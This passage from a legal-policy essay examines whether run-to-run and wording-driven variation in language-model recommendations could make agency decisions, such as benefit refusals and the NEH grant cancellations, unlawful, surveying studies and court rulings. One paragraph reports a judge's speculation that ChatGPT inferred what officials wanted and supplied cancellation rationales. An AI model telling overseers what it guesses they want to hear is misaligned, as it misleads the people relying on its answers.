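If a model gives the same answer in all 20 runs of a question, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of the other answer is about 14 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 runs that all agree. Some of the questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted as stable were therefore probably unstable. A single conflicting answer, however, is enough to show that the model's answers can vary.

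The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true at temperature zero. If batch size causes the variation, 20 requests sent within a minute might all return the same output because they were processed in batches of similar size. An agency should therefore spread its test over different days and times.

Testing many files a few times each is a more efficient way to estimate variation across a caseload than testing one file many times. If an agency ran 1,000 typical files twice and the recommendations differed on 50, it could estimate that two runs would differ on 5 percent of its files, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Baker could not tell from that estimate whether his own file was one of those likely to get different recommendations.

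### When the wording changes

Real claimants never submit identical files. Adams's and Baker's doctors described the same limitation in different words, so running the model repeatedly on either file cannot show whether the wording affected the output. To test that, researchers have to change the wording and keep everything else the same.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes to test whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. In one dispute, a driver's GPS system is damaged in an accident, and the question is whether it counts as a car accessory under his policy. The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some changes were trivial, such as writing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or reversing the order of the two possible answers. Other versions asked whether the model disagreed with a statement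 that the driver was covered. The researchers tested 14 open models and GPT-4, and concluded that slight changes of format could lead to "wildly different conclusions". They warn that someone with an interest in the result could exploit this by choosing a favourable phrasing.

The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. It recorded only the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason first, and some of the phrasings contained a double negative that might confuse a person too. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. But reversing "yes or no" should not confuse anybody. Purushothama and colleagues also describe similar earlier findings by Choi, who tested several models on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions.

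Newer models have done better on simple classification. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models on 1,260 real public comments about a US Agriculture Department rule on what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The researchers asked each model whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and what its main argument was. They wrote the instructions in five ways, for example with synonyms, bullet points or a request to answer as a senior policy analyst. On a sample of 150 comments that the researchers had classified by hand, every model got between 92 and 97 percent of the positions right under every version.

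A model can be about equally accurate under two sets of instructions and still answer individual comments differently. GPT-5.4 got 140 of the 150 comments right with one set of instructions and 138 with another. Its answers would differ on only two comments if the 10 it got wrong with the first set were also wrong with the second, and on 22, still under 15 percent, if it made its mistakes on entirely different comments.

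The main arguments varied far more. GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into 288 themes when the instructions were brief and 196 when they were detailed. On average, two lists from the same model under different instructions shared 13 percent of their labels, and two lists from different models shared 3 percent. Najera and colleagues point out that these figures exaggerate the problem, because two names for the same theme count as different themes. They also ran each version of these instructions only once per model, so some of the difference may be run-to-run variation.

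That experiment changed the agency's instructions and kept the comments the same, so strictly it measured version variation. It still matters for benefits agencies, because a manager who tidies a prompt's wording may change which points a summary mentions, even if the simple classifications stay the same. An official who reads only the summary could then see Baker's ten-minute limit under one prompt and miss it under the next.

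Researchers have also tried to train models to ignore phrasing. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, grouped prompts that should receive equivalent answers and rewarded a model for answering each group consistently. In one pair of prompts, a student asked which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, and the only difference was whether the student was described as a boy or a girl. The training reduced the variation, but the model was a very small version of Llama 3. The method also compares how much information the answers contain. An approval and a refusal could contain the same amount, so a benefits agency would need to reward matching outcomes instead.

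### Why repeatable output can still treat like cases differently

Prabhune and colleagues note that neither setting the temperature to zero nor giving the model the same reference documents ensures the same answer to reworded questions. This is because repeatable software guarantees only that the same text will produce the same output. Adams's and Baker's files are different texts, and the software has no information about which differences are relevant under the benefit rules. It could approve every file that says "cannot stand for more than ten minutes", refuse every otherwise identical file that says "approximately ten minutes", and still be repeatable.

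Fixing the settings can even make unequal treatment more certain. Suppose the model gives its recommendation as a single word and, only because the two doctors used different phrasing, puts the probability of approval at 0.6 for Adams and 0.4 for Baker. If the software draws at random in proportion to these figures, the two men get different answers 52 percent of the time, and in some of those cases Baker is the one approved. If it always takes the likelier word, it approves Adams and rejects Baker every time. With majority voting, they get different answers 57 percent of the time with five runs each, and about 96 percent of the time with 101 runs. Both methods remove chance but keep the full effect of an irrelevant phrase.

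Rerunning the same file would not reveal this. The agency could submit Baker's file 300 times, get 300 refusals and conclude that its model was consistent. A better test would be to rewrite each file in a sample several ways, without changing any relevant fact, and run every version several times. If the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version, the phrasing is affecting them.

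An agency could also try to remove differences in wording before the model makes a recommendation. Staff, or a model given only that task, could enter the facts of each claim in a standard form, with boxes for age, past work and how long the claimant can stand. If the entries for Adams and Baker were the same, the recommending model would receive identical text, and repeatable software would have to give both claimants the same recommendation. Mistakes in the form would also be easier to find than mistakes in a recommendation, because anyone can check a box against the doctor's report. But unusual circumstances may not fit any box, and somebody would have to decide whether "approximately ten minutes" and "not more than ten minutes" belong in the same one. That decision depends on which differences matter under the benefit rules, and with a form an official would make it openly and once for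 all claimants.

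## How AI-assisted decisions have fared under challenge so far

In spring 2025 two US officials asked ChatGPT one loosely worded question about a long list of humanities grants and used the answers to decide which grants to cancel. The resulting lawsuit, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), produced the leading American ruling on a government decision made with a language model. Judge Colleen McMahon held that cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, was unlawful because it violated freedom of speech and equal protection and because the officials had no authority to cancel grants. She did not decide whether the cancellation was also arbitrary and capricious, so the ruling gives limited guidance on inconsistent outputs.

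### How officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum programmes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable". In March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before.

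Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted each grant's short description to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and explain, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

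ChatGPT classified a whaling museum's new exhibit, built around a full-size whale skeleton, as DEI because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience. It also classified a scholarly edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome as DEI because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It gave a project to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra the same label because the project would share "valuable cultural heritage".

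McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This is speculation, and the question's wording may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture. But if Fox asked about many grants in one long conversation, the earlier answers could have influenced the later ones, and a grant's place in the list might have affected its classification.

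Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for cancellation, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the task, and that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationales showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from outside the agency's email system. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived.

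The letter quoted in the opinion told grantees that the agency was moving its money in a new direction to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. A court reviewing only the decision and its stated reasons would have had little else to examine. McMahon saw the prompt and the spreadsheets because she had ordered the government to complete its record and let the grantees question officials under oath. Some messages that officials sent on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, were gone. She refused to penalise the government for this, because the grantees had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

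### What the judge decided

The free speech claim succeeded because the government may not withdraw a benefit from people to punish their views. The government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. The judge accepted that Congress can limit what a programme pays for, but Congress had set no such limit here. It created the NEH to support private scholars expressing their own ideas, and specifically told it to fund work reflecting the diversity of American culture. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because it associated them with DEI. It cancelled others because the previous administration had awarded them, which the judge treated as discrimination based on political association.

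Under the First Amendment, it did not matter whether ChatGPT had classified the grants correctly, because officials who punish someone for a view violate the amendment even if they are mistaken about what the person thinks. McMahon discussed the strangest classifications for several pages, then wrote that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not the labels were coherent. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, classifications such as those involving the whale skeleton and the Roman laws might have been central, because *State Farm* forbids explanations that run counter to the evidence.

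The equal protection claim concerned the use of race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose grants. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". Many of ChatGPT's rationales for answering yes then cited only a project's connection with a particular group. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT because the film was "focused on a singular race".

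Courts allow the government to classify people by race only if it has a compelling purpose and the classification is closely fitted to that purpose. The government did not seriously try to meet this test. It argued for a much more lenient one and said it was rewarding merit and reducing waste. The judge found the cancellations would fail even the lenient test, because a project's connection with an ethnic group does not show its merit or its cost.

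The third ground was DOGE's lack of authority. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally hear from an advisory council first. No statute gave DOGE any power over the grants, and the President's orders gave it only an advisory role. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, but the judge disagreed, calling his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

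This part of the ruling concerns people taking over an official's power. It does not bar an official who has the power to decide from relying on ChatGPT. The official who signed Baker's refusal presumably had that power, so Baker could not make the same argument. He might come closer to it if he could show that managers had forbidden staff to depart from the model's recommendations.

The grantees had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary and capricious. In July 2025 McMahon had found that a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was likely to succeed, but only insofar as it rested on the free speech violation. Before her final ruling, two emergency orders from the U.S. Supreme Court cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants. Claims for money owed under government contracts generally belong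 in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. One group of grantees conceded that the orders appeared to block its claim, but reserved the point for appeal. McMahon did not decide the claim because winning it would have brought the grantees nothing more. The doubt about jurisdiction concerns grants and contracts, and it should not affect a claim for disability benefits.

The judge ordered the government to rescind the letters and barred it from ending the same grants for the same or similar reasons. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and the agency may still end an individual grant on lawful grounds. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still listed as ongoing in late August. The appeals court could change any part of the ruling.

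### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's

The government argued that if the labels discriminated against anybody's views, ChatGPT was to blame. McMahon compared this to a lawyer filing invented citations and blaming the software. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the standard, which was whether a project related "at all" to DEI. Fox had copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. He also defended some of the rationales under oath and admitted that he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT did not discriminate by race.

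She concluded that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, they are its own "for constitutional purposes". Blaming the AI would probably work no better for an agency in an ordinary administrative case, because the court there also reviews what the agency did.

The wholesale copying made this an easy case. If an official instead checked every recommendation and rejected one in ten, the rejections would be good evidence that the official exercised judgment, which was missing here. But the agency would still be responsible for the other nine, because the official adopted them.

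If the same reasoning applies to benefits, an agency that adopts a model's recommendations to approve Adams and refuse Baker has made both decisions itself. The reasoning applies less easily to a recommendation that no official saw, such as an approval the model produced when it was run a second time on Baker's file.

### Different answers for similar projects

The grants case includes two projects rather like Adams and Baker. One was a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans of the Second World War and later conflicts. In the other, veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas would read and discuss literature about war. ChatGPT answered yes for the first, because the project would recognise the contributions of Chinese American veterans, and no for the second, because it "focuses on veterans". DOGE marked only the first for cancellation.

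McMahon ruled that treating the two veterans' projects differently was race discrimination. She found that the projects did not differ in waste or in the merit of the veterans' service, and that the ethnicity of one group explained the result. The grantees could instead have argued that nobody had given a good reason for the difference, but that argument would have been much weaker. The government could have responded by looking for a relevant distinction between the projects, whereas it was not allowed to rely on race.

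The two answers are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in general. The descriptions differed in several ways, and ChatGPT answered only once for each, so a second run might have reversed either answer. The judge did not have to rely on this comparison, because she had Fox's own testimony and hundreds of rationales that referred to race, sex or another protected characteristic. She also had the list of surviving grants, which included work on Victorian poets and a German theologian but apparently nothing about Indigenous Americans.

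McDonald's testimony showed another inconsistency. He could not say why a project to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia had survived when others that touched on inclusiveness had not. In *Westar*, the energy regulator lost because it could not justify a similar difference in treatment. Here the judge instead treated the testimony as evidence that McDonald had not really made the decisions.

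When staff had rated a grant "not applicable" but ChatGPT answered yes, DOGE had two conflicting assessments and followed the one that favoured cancellation. This resembles the example in which a clerk runs Baker's file twice and the official sees only the refusal. The comparison is imperfect because staff and ChatGPT answered different questions. Staff had rated how strongly a grant promoted DEI, while Fox asked ChatGPT whether it related to DEI at all, so some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions.

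Wording may have mattered too. The whaling museum had used the word "inclusive" in its description, and ChatGPT repeated it in its rationale. ChatGPT might have answered "no" for a museum that planned the same exhibit but called it "open to everyone." The opinion describes no test of this. The court found that DOGE treated similar projects differently on forbidden grounds, but the opinion does not address whether ChatGPT's answers varied by chance or whether such variation would be unlawful.

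The ruling shows that a court can examine an automated process as a whole. McMahon let the scholars sue on behalf of nearly everyone who had lost a grant, although the scholarly associations and their members had their own case. The government objected that she would have to check whether each grant's DEI label was correct. She answered that the same people had applied the same process to everybody, so she could decide once whether it was lawful. This partly addresses the complaint, made by those who favour legislation, that judges see only one decision at a time.

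Benefit claimants might use the same approach to argue that an agency had relied on a model it had never tested. The approach would work less well for a complaint like Baker's, who says that the agency treated him differently from Adams. Another claimant would need a different comparator, so a judge would have to consider whether the two cases in each pair were alike.

### Earlier cases about algorithms

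Americans challenged automated decisions before language models came into use. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a statistical program that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss those with low ratings. The program's supplier treated its workings as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process by giving them no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their other constitutional claims. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverified scores.

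The teachers complained about secrecy, and the judge did not find that the program scored identical teachers differently. By contrast, an agency that uses a language model has the file and the instructions but may get a different recommendation when it runs them again. Baker could adapt the Houston argument and say that he cannot check a recommendation that nobody can reproduce. The agency would answer that he can check the letter against his medical file, which the teachers could not do with a bare score. That answer is much weaker if the official simply followed the model.

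Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person needed a week. The state then replaced that judgment with an algorithm, and some people lost many hours of care although their health had not improved. The state defended the algorithm as more objective than the nurses, much as supporters of AI now compare models with inconsistent officials. During a lawsuit over the algorithm, lawyers for the disabled people discovered that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment.

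The ruling therefore depended on how the state had adopted the algorithm, not on the state's argument that it treated like cases more consistently than the nurses had. The cerebral palsy error also shows the limits of that argument, because software can be consistent and still wrong, as Robodebt was.

### Immigration and asylum tools

Kémy Adé, the health scientist whose Canadian refusal relied on job duties that an AI tool had invented, did not need a comparator either. If the department's tool had described another scientist's work correctly, that would have been evidence of inconsistency, but it would have added little to her case because a decision based on invented facts is open to challenge however the department treated anyone else. Applicants who find such a plain mistake have little reason to try to prove that the model's answers vary, which is harder.

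In Britain, the Home Office has tested two AI tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the interview with the applicant, and the other searches guidance on conditions in the applicant's country. The department's own evaluation, published in 2025, found that the summary tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37. It also reported that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and that the department had removed those summaries from the pilot.

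That figure measures faulty summaries, not whether the same interview would produce the same summary twice. Two summaries can both be accurate but include different details. This could matter a great deal in asylum cases, because officials often disbelieve people whose accounts seem to contain gaps or contradictions. Suppose two applicants each give a date that explains an apparent contradiction, but the tool includes the date in only one of the summaries. An official who relied on the summaries might believe one applicant and not the other. Reading both transcripts in full would prevent this, but would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

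## Whether a claimant could win on output variation alone

None of these challengers won on the ground that a model had given different answers to the same question, so Baker would be making a new argument. If he could show only that the model's answers vary, he would probably lose. He would have a much better case if he could also show that the official signed whatever the model recommended, because chance would then have decided his claim. Most of the legal rules he would need are settled, but no court appears to have applied them to this kind of variation.

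### Proving that the model affected the refusal

Baker must first prove that the agency used a model on his claim and that the output influenced the result. The challengers in the grants case had unusually good proof. The documents overwhelmingly contradicted the acting chairman's testimony that he had made the final decision, so McMahon could reject it. Without such documents, a judge would normally have to take testimony like his seriously.

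Baker starts with only a letter, but the Privacy Act lets him ask for the records the agency holds about him. If they include a recommendation in the same words as the letter, he has good evidence that the official copied it. Otherwise, the presumption that officials do their work properly counts against him. Claimants in Britain face the same problem, and the Public Law Project is studying what they need to know about a system, and at what stage, to bring an effective case. Canadian judges who follow *Haghshenas* also expect applicants to produce evidence of what the software did.

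### Using Baker's own file as the comparator

Baker next needs a like case. Adams's case would qualify, but Baker is unlikely to find it. The companies in *Westar* and *Grayscale* could point to an agency's dealings with other companies, but medical files are confidential, and the agency generally could not give Baker Adams's file without consent or a court order.

With a language model, someone can also run Baker's own file again and compare the results. If the second run recommends approval, the agency cannot point to a difference in age, work history or medical evidence, because both runs used the same file.

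The American rule on unexplained inconsistency compares how an agency treated two parties, and here there is only one. The agency never approved anyone on the basis of the second output. A court could therefore say, consistently with all the existing cases, that Baker has no comparator. The rerun is more useful as evidence of how the agency reached its decision. It suggests that the contents of the file did not determine the recommendation, so Baker can argue, without relying on Adams, that the agency decided his claim by chance.

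### What a rerun proves

A rerun is good evidence only if it uses the same model version, settings and instructions as the original. Otherwise a different answer may just be version variation. If Baker's lawyer pasted the file into a public chatbot, the answer would be almost no evidence of how the agency's system behaves. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the model could have recommended approval, not that the official would have agreed.

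A New York judge ran a similar test in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a trust dispute in which an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his estimate of lost investment value. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund would have become. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024). They differed by about 0.3 percent, but Schopf thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, he also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it answered that experts should always verify them.

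Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose evidence produced with AI and that the court must hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it, according to Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence*. This ruling need not exclude Baker's rerun, because he would offer it only to show that the output changed. He wants to prove that the model is unreliable, so the court would not have to believe the second output.

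*Weber* is weak authority against an agency because it is a ruling on trial evidence by a state court that handles estates. Stein et al. (2026) apply a similar standard to judges' use of language models to interpret legal texts. They ask whether the methods are "consistent and reproducible enough" for high-stakes use, and find that the experimental results used to support these methods are often arbitrary.

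A more serious obstacle for Baker is that federal courts judge a decision on the administrative record as it stood when the agency decided. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the e-cigarette case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider a study that the companies cited because it was newer than their applications and outside the record. A rerun that Baker commissions for his lawsuit would also be too new and outside the record. Courts do make exceptions, for instance to have a technical subject explained. Baker could argue that a judge cannot assess a recommendation without knowing how stable it is, but it is not yet clear whether that would work.

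Baker would do better to get the file rerun in time to submit the result during an internal appeal. It would then be in the record, and the agency would have to address it. But an appeal usually produces a new decision, and if a second official reads the file carefully and refuses him again, the first run no longer matters much. If the agency itself ran the file twice before the official signed, Baker could argue that both outputs belonged in the record from the start.

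English courts also mostly consider only the material the decision-maker had, but they admit some expert evidence of technical mistakes. The High Court did so in 2018, when it overturned a legal aid fee cut based on faulty statistics.

### Whether an agency may decide by chance

Baker must also show that nothing relevant under the benefit rules explains the difference. If he compares his case with Adams's, the agency can defend itself with any real distinction between them that it relied on at the time. No such distinction exists if he relies instead on a rerun with everything unchanged.

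The closest American authority is Justice Kagan's opinion in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), a deportation case in the U.S. Supreme Court. Joel Judulang came to the United States from the Philippines at age eight. In 1988 he took part in a fight in which someone else shot and killed a person, and he pleaded guilty to manslaughter. When the government tried to deport him in 2005, he wanted to apply for discretionary permission to stay.

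The Board of Immigration Appeals allowed such applications only if the legal category used to deport a person covered roughly the same crimes as a category used to turn people away at the border. The government had put Judulang in a category for violent crimes. He could not apply because that category also covered simple assault and minor burglary, which the nearest border category did not, even though he had committed neither. The result could also depend on which category an official chose. Someone who arrived in 1984 and committed manslaughter in 1988 fitted two categories, and could apply under only one.

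The Court held the policy arbitrary and capricious. Kagan wrote that the Board might have had good reasons to limit these applications, but that if it did so by flipping a coin, "we would reverse the policy in an instant". It made no difference that the Board might have imposed a limit on "other, more rational bases". She also objected that one person could face deportation while another in an identical situation could stay, because different officials handled their cases.

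Baker could argue that the software's random choice of a word is as irrelevant to his spine as minor burglary was to Judulang. Settled law requires an agency to base its choices on relevant factors, but it is an inference that a random draw inside a model breaks this rule. The coin flip in *Judulang* was only an illustration, and the Board had adopted its policy on purpose, whereas nobody at Baker's agency chose to decide by chance. Still, if managers know that the model's answers vary and let officials sign them unread, they have in effect accepted decisions made by chance.

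Courts take a severe view of judges who toss coins. In *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. Shull* (2007), a judge who had to decide which of two parents would have the better part of a holiday with their child tossed a coin twice in the courtroom. He said that he had wanted to encourage them to settle the matter themselves and that neither had objected. In an opinion by Justice Keenan, the Virginia Supreme Court answered that decisions must rest on evidence and law, and that a toss subjects people to "games of chance in serious matters". It removed him from office, partly for this and partly for making a woman in another case lower her trousers in court to show a wound, which it considered even worse.

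The law allows some decisions by lot. Congress created a lottery that offers visas to randomly chosen applicants from countries that send few immigrants, and in the 1980s it let the Federal Communications Commission award some licences the same way. In both cases there were more qualified applicants than places, and Congress had openly authorised the draw. A disability office has no such limit and must pay everyone who qualifies. Baker also never knew he was in a draw, because his letter gave medical reasons.

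### Whether both answers might be lawful

The agency's best reply is that a model's conclusions vary mainly on borderline files, where an official could lawfully decide either way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected contradictory but soundly reasoned answers, which are some evidence for this. The agency would argue that if a reasonable official could have refused Baker, he has lost nothing he was entitled to.

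Baker can answer that a range of lawful outcomes does not permit an agency to choose among them by chance. Courts allow the range out of respect for an official's judgment, and perhaps no official exercised judgment here. *Chenery* supports him, because a court may not uphold a decision on a ground that the agency could have adopted but did not. So does Kagan's point that a better reason for limiting applications would not have made a coin flip lawful. In *Shull*, the judge could presumably have given either parent the better part of the holiday, but tossing a coin to decide was still misconduct.

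When the evidence is evenly balanced, the law also usually requires that the side with the burden of proof loses. This rule may be harsh on claimants, but it gives Adams and Baker the same answer.

The weakness in Baker's answer is that a human decision in a close case may also be close to chance, as the research on asylum officers and judges suggests. A court that applied his argument consistently might have to condemn many ordinary decisions. It could avoid this by asking only whether someone considered the evidence, however imperfectly. This seems the better view, but it is an inference from cases about other issues, and a judge who thinks a sound letter is enough would reject it.

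### If the official says he agreed with the model

The agency will probably say that the official read Baker's file and reached the same conclusion as the model. If that is true, most of Baker's case fails, because the model's advice could have been different but a person with the power to decide made up his own mind. Courts start by presuming that the official did so, and under *Morgan* Baker normally cannot question him about how he reached the decision.

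The defence is weaker if the official would have signed either recommendation. Pairs of like cases in which the model gave opposite recommendations are better evidence of this than a high overall rate of agreement, since officials should usually agree with a model that is usually right. Suppose an agency finds 200 pairs in which the model recommended approval for one claimant and refusal for the other, and officials followed both recommendations in 190 of them. It would be hard to believe that the officials were exercising independent judgment. A court might find such figures enough to overcome the presumption, but none has yet had to decide.

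An agency can strengthen its position in advance. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests supervising a model much as one supervises junior employees, by rigorously reviewing its work and having procedures to ensure the review happens. Ascher would bar agencies from using a model for any task where they cannot practicably check its output. To check a recommendation on a disability claim, a reviewer would have to read the medical file.

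A Canadian court that followed *Haghshenas* would probably treat the official's signature as nearly decisive, although a claimant could use *Khosravi* to argue that the software distorted what the official saw. In Britain, Baker would instead argue that the official had handed over a decision that the law assigned to the official.

### Whether the error was harmless

Even if the agency acted unlawfully, Baker could lose because the error made no difference. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error, so the challenger normally has to show harm. This is hard to reconcile with *Chenery*, under which a court that finds a fault usually returns the case to the agency instead of guessing what the agency would have done. In *Wages* the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the tension between its earlier decisions but did not fully resolve it.

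The facts of *Wages* resemble what might happen if an agency reran a claimant's file. The Food and Drug Administration had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be "critical", then refused their applications without considering the plans. It argued that this did no harm, because it had later read nearly identical plans from other companies and refused those companies too. Baker's agency could likewise rerun his file after he sued, get another refusal and argue that the first output had not mattered.

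The Court did not resolve the argument. It noted that the agency could cite no case where a later decision had made an earlier misunderstanding of the law harmless. It quoted an old article by Judge Henry Friendly, who thought courts should generally return a case even when they see a strong possibility of the same result. But it said that returning a case is pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the decision. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) points out that the lower court had to work out the rest with little guidance.

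In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Nicholas Bagley finds the Court's remark puzzling because the agency had broken a promise to read the plans, not misread a law. He wants courts to be fairly forgiving of such errors. He also reports that courts excuse errors most often in immigration and disability cases like Baker's, where the weaknesses of a claim are often plain from the record.

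Variation helps Baker argue that the error was not harmless. If the model recommends approval in three runs out of ten, the agency can hardly say that the refusal was certain. If it recommends refusal in 300 runs out of 300, any random element probably made no difference to him. A borderline file therefore weakens the agency's harmless-error argument, although it also makes the refusal easier to defend as reasonable.

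A court in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different. A model that recommended rejecting the claimant's application in 95 percent of runs might meet that test if officials followed its recommendations, but 60 percent should not be enough. Canadian courts are more cautious about predicting the result. Under *Vavilov*, they may decline to send a case back to the decision-maker if only one outcome was possible. A model's changing answers would tend to show that more than one was.

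### What Baker would win

If Baker wins, the judge will normally set aside the refusal and return his claim to the agency, leaving him with only a pending application. The scholars in the grants case did better because they already held their grants. The judge restored them and barred the government from giving the money to others, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

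The agency could then run Baker's file through the same model. If the model recommends approval in three runs out of ten and officials always follow it, his win gives him a 30 percent chance of getting the benefit. He might also be refused again, with a more carefully written letter.

A judge could say that relying on another unread recommendation would also be unlawful, but probably could not order the agency to run each file through the AI system five times and take the majority result. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires. The most useful ruling for Baker would be that an official must personally weigh the evidence, since existing law already supports this and it would prevent a second run of the system from deciding the case.

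The judge might also send the case back to the agency without setting the refusal aside, leaving Baker without the benefit while the agency reconsidered. The D.C. Circuit sometimes does this, though Bagley notes that the practice is controversial.

### How much depends on the model's task

Baker's claim is strongest if officials sign the model's recommendations without considering the files. Random variation in the model's output then determines who gets the benefit, and *Judulang* applies fairly directly. He would still need to prove that officials do this.

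Suppose instead that the agency uses a model to choose which benefit recipients to investigate. Someone whose file the model marks "investigate" in one run and "leave alone" in the next has a very weak claim. American courts usually wait for a final decision before they step in, and they give agencies wide freedom over whom to pursue. Agencies can rarely investigate everyone, and some choose people at random, as the tax authorities do for some audits. Random selection also keeps officials from singling out their enemies. A claimant would do better to show that the model favoured some groups over others. The position changes if the agency stops payments as soon as the model selects someone, since the selection then has the effect of a decision.

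In the third use, an official decides to refuse Baker and then asks a model to write the reasons. Different runs might produce different explanations, but none of them affects the result, so Baker has no unequal treatment to complain of. He could still use the variation to challenge the stated reasons. If one run cites his ability to do seated work and the next cites gaps in his medical treatment, he can ask which was the official's reason. If neither was, the letter does not give the real grounds for the refusal. This challenge fails if the official had a reason and the model only phrased it.

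| What the model does | Best argument | Main obstacle | Strength of a claim based on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively decides | Chance settled the result | Proving that officials did not exercise judgment | Fairly strong, but untested |
| Selects people to investigate | Little beyond bias | Selection is discretionary and often lawful at random | Very weak |
| Drafts reasons after an official decides | The stated reason is not the real one | The official may have held that reason all along | Weak, though the reasons may be open to attack |

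### Challenging the whole system

Claimants could also challenge the agency's decision to let officials rely on a model without checking how often its answers vary. They would not need to find anyone like Adams, because a test on a sample of files would show the variation. If two runs disagree on 5 percent of files, a second run would change the recommendation for about 5,000 of every 100,000 claimants.

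*State Farm* would support the claim, since an agency that never asked whether its model gives repeatable answers has arguably ignored an important aspect of the problem. *Judulang* also helps, because the Court rejected a general policy in a case brought by one man. The Regulatory Review points out that courts cannot see into officials' minds and often check an agency's procedures instead. A claimant challenging an untested model would be asking them to do the same.

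In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that claimants must challenge a particular agency action, not the general way an agency runs a programme. A written instruction to use the model on every claim would probably count as an agency action, but an unwritten habit of pasting files into a chatbot might not. A year later, in *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center*, the Court let farm workers challenge the immigration service's general practices for handling their applications, so a claim about how an agency processes cases might still succeed. In the UK, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling discourages statistical challenges to a policy.

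The agency could also defend the system by showing that its officials disagreed more often than the model does, but that defence would not work against Baker alone. A challenge to the whole system is therefore most promising against an agency that tested nothing, while an individual claim is most promising if the agency's files contain two conflicting recommendations for the same person. A claimant with both kinds of evidence could bring both claims and use his own file to show how the system works in practice.

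## What records would satisfy a reviewing court

Judges have ruled only on whether particular documents were missing, and no court has endorsed a complete list of the records an agency needs to defend an AI-assisted decision. An American judge and a Canadian judge reached nearly opposite results on missing documents, mostly because they had different ideas of what a court reviews.

### Two rulings on missing records

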